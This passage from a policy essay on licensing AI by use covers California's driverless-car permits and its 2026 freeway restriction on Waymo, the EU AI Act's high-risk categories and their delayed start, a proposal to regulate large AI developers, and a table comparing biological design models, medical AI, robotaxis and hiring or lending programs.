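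Under updated rules described by Automotive Fleet, a company must complete the stages in order, with 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for an ordinary car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. To carry passengers, it also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency.

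The test miles reveal obvious faults but can't establish that a car is safe. Suppose human drivers average one injury crash every 250,000 miles. A driverless car five times as dangerous would still have about a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. So the state also needs the power to act on what happens after it grants a permit.

California's DMV used that power in November 2026. Cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order changed Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo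 Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. The rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The California restriction will last until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

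Waymo's own comparisons show far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for human drivers. They are weaker evidence about deaths because American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a difference takes much longer to detect. An average over all roads can also hide a weakness, such as trouble with construction zones on freeways.

The order was therefore reasonable even if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall. If the DMV could only approve or ban the service, it would have had to either tolerate the fault or take the cars off city streets, where they may be preventing injuries. The DMV can also go further when necessary. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

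A company needs evidence to regain a lost permission or add a new one. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would require a company to drive 25,000 test miles under the new conditions before expanding its permit.

### Europe's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act applies licensing by use to much more than cars and hospitals. It classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as machines, elevators or medical devices, or if people use it for sensitive purposes in eight areas:

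- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and let people oversee it. In most of the eight areas, the company assesses its own compliance and registers the system, so the law works more like a general license than an individual one. A program that does only a narrow task, such as sorting incoming documents, can be exempt from these duties if it doesn't build profiles of people.

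The case for such rules differs from the case for licensing dangerous pathogens. A hiring program that wrongly rejects someone does limited harm, and its developer could probably afford the damages. But the applicant may never learn that a program made the decision, let alone that it was biased. This is Shavell's problem of the injurer who is never sued, and it gets worse if many employers use the same program.

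Nobody yet knows how well the European rules work, because most of the duties haven't started. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive purposes and August 2027 for the regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely mostly on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

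### The model, the use or the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They suggest that the rules cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI.

They object that regulating uses burdens an enormous number of people who have little control over the technology. A 2025 Texas bill would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to a job, a loan or similar opportunities. They point out that even advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Such paperwork could discourage the ordinary experiments businesses use to discover what a new technology is good for.

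Regulating models is hard partly because developers keep changing them, and partly because some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or connect a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge to a weaker one that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the company manages its risks badly. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for the FDA to approve drugs one at a time.

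Ball and Ramakrishnan say that courts already know how to treat related companies as one if a company tries to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They take more seriously the objection that smaller developers might eventually build dangerous models too. They argue that rules for large companies would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers.

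Biological design models show that this gap already matters. Training the largest version of Evo 2 would take about 1.6 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of top speed. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs less than $5 million, or under half a percent of the suggested spending threshold. Even a much richer developer might not be covered, because the sample law applies to AI for "a wide range of intellectual tasks". Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left specialized models out of their proposal.

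Their criticism of regulating uses is also less persuasive outside general-purpose AI. The Texas bill would have covered a great many small decisions, whereas the FDA and the DMV each license a well-defined activity that they understood before AI was involved.

### Specialized models and the seven criteria

| Criterion | Biological design models | Medical AI | Driverless cars | AI that screens people for jobs or loans |
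|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of hazard | Potentially very high, but only with laboratory skill | Moderate: one fault can affect many patients | Moderate: one fault can affect a whole fleet | Low for each decision, higher if many firms use one program |
| Bottleneck | Weak for models, stronger for DNA | Strong: device makers and hospitals | Strong: a few companies, all using public roads | Weak: many suppliers and users |
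| Verifiability | Poor for use, better for DNA orders | Good for accuracy, poor so far for benefit to patients | Good: the cars drive in public | Fair, if inspectors can see the records |
| Outside availability | High: many models are open | Matters little: local hospitals need cleared devices | Matters little: the car has to use local roads | Matters little: the employer or bank is local |
| Separability | Low in the model, high at the DNA supplier | High: clearance is for a stated use | High: officials can close only freeways | Fair: the law can name particular decisions |
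| Benefit of wide use | Large | Large | Large if the cars are safer than people | Moderate |
| Reversibility | None for published weights | Good: companies can recall devices | High: a permit can change in a day | Good for the program, poor for people already rejected |

Individual licenses suit medical AI and driverless cars because the companies want to operate openly and can't easily do so without permission. Even a foreign robotaxi company needs California's permission to carry passengers in Los Angeles. Hiring and lending programs are too numerous and varied for individual review, but regulators could still catch bad ones through published conditions and inspections.

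Licensing uses wouldn't work for biological models, since nobody planning an attack would apply. It would be better to place controls on DNA suppliers, and to restrict data or access only for the few models that add substantially to the danger.

No criterion gives a reason to license spam filters, spelling checkers, photo sorters, film recommendations or programs that play chess. The worst a spam filter normally does is hide an important email, and its user can switch it off. If a license review costs $100,000 and the program's expected harm is $10,000, licensing it loses $90,000 even if that prevents all the harm.

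Whether a specialized model needs a license should depend on its use, as with electric motors and lamps. A program that sorts vacation photos needs no license, but a company that sells the same program to detect skin cancer should have to show that it works.
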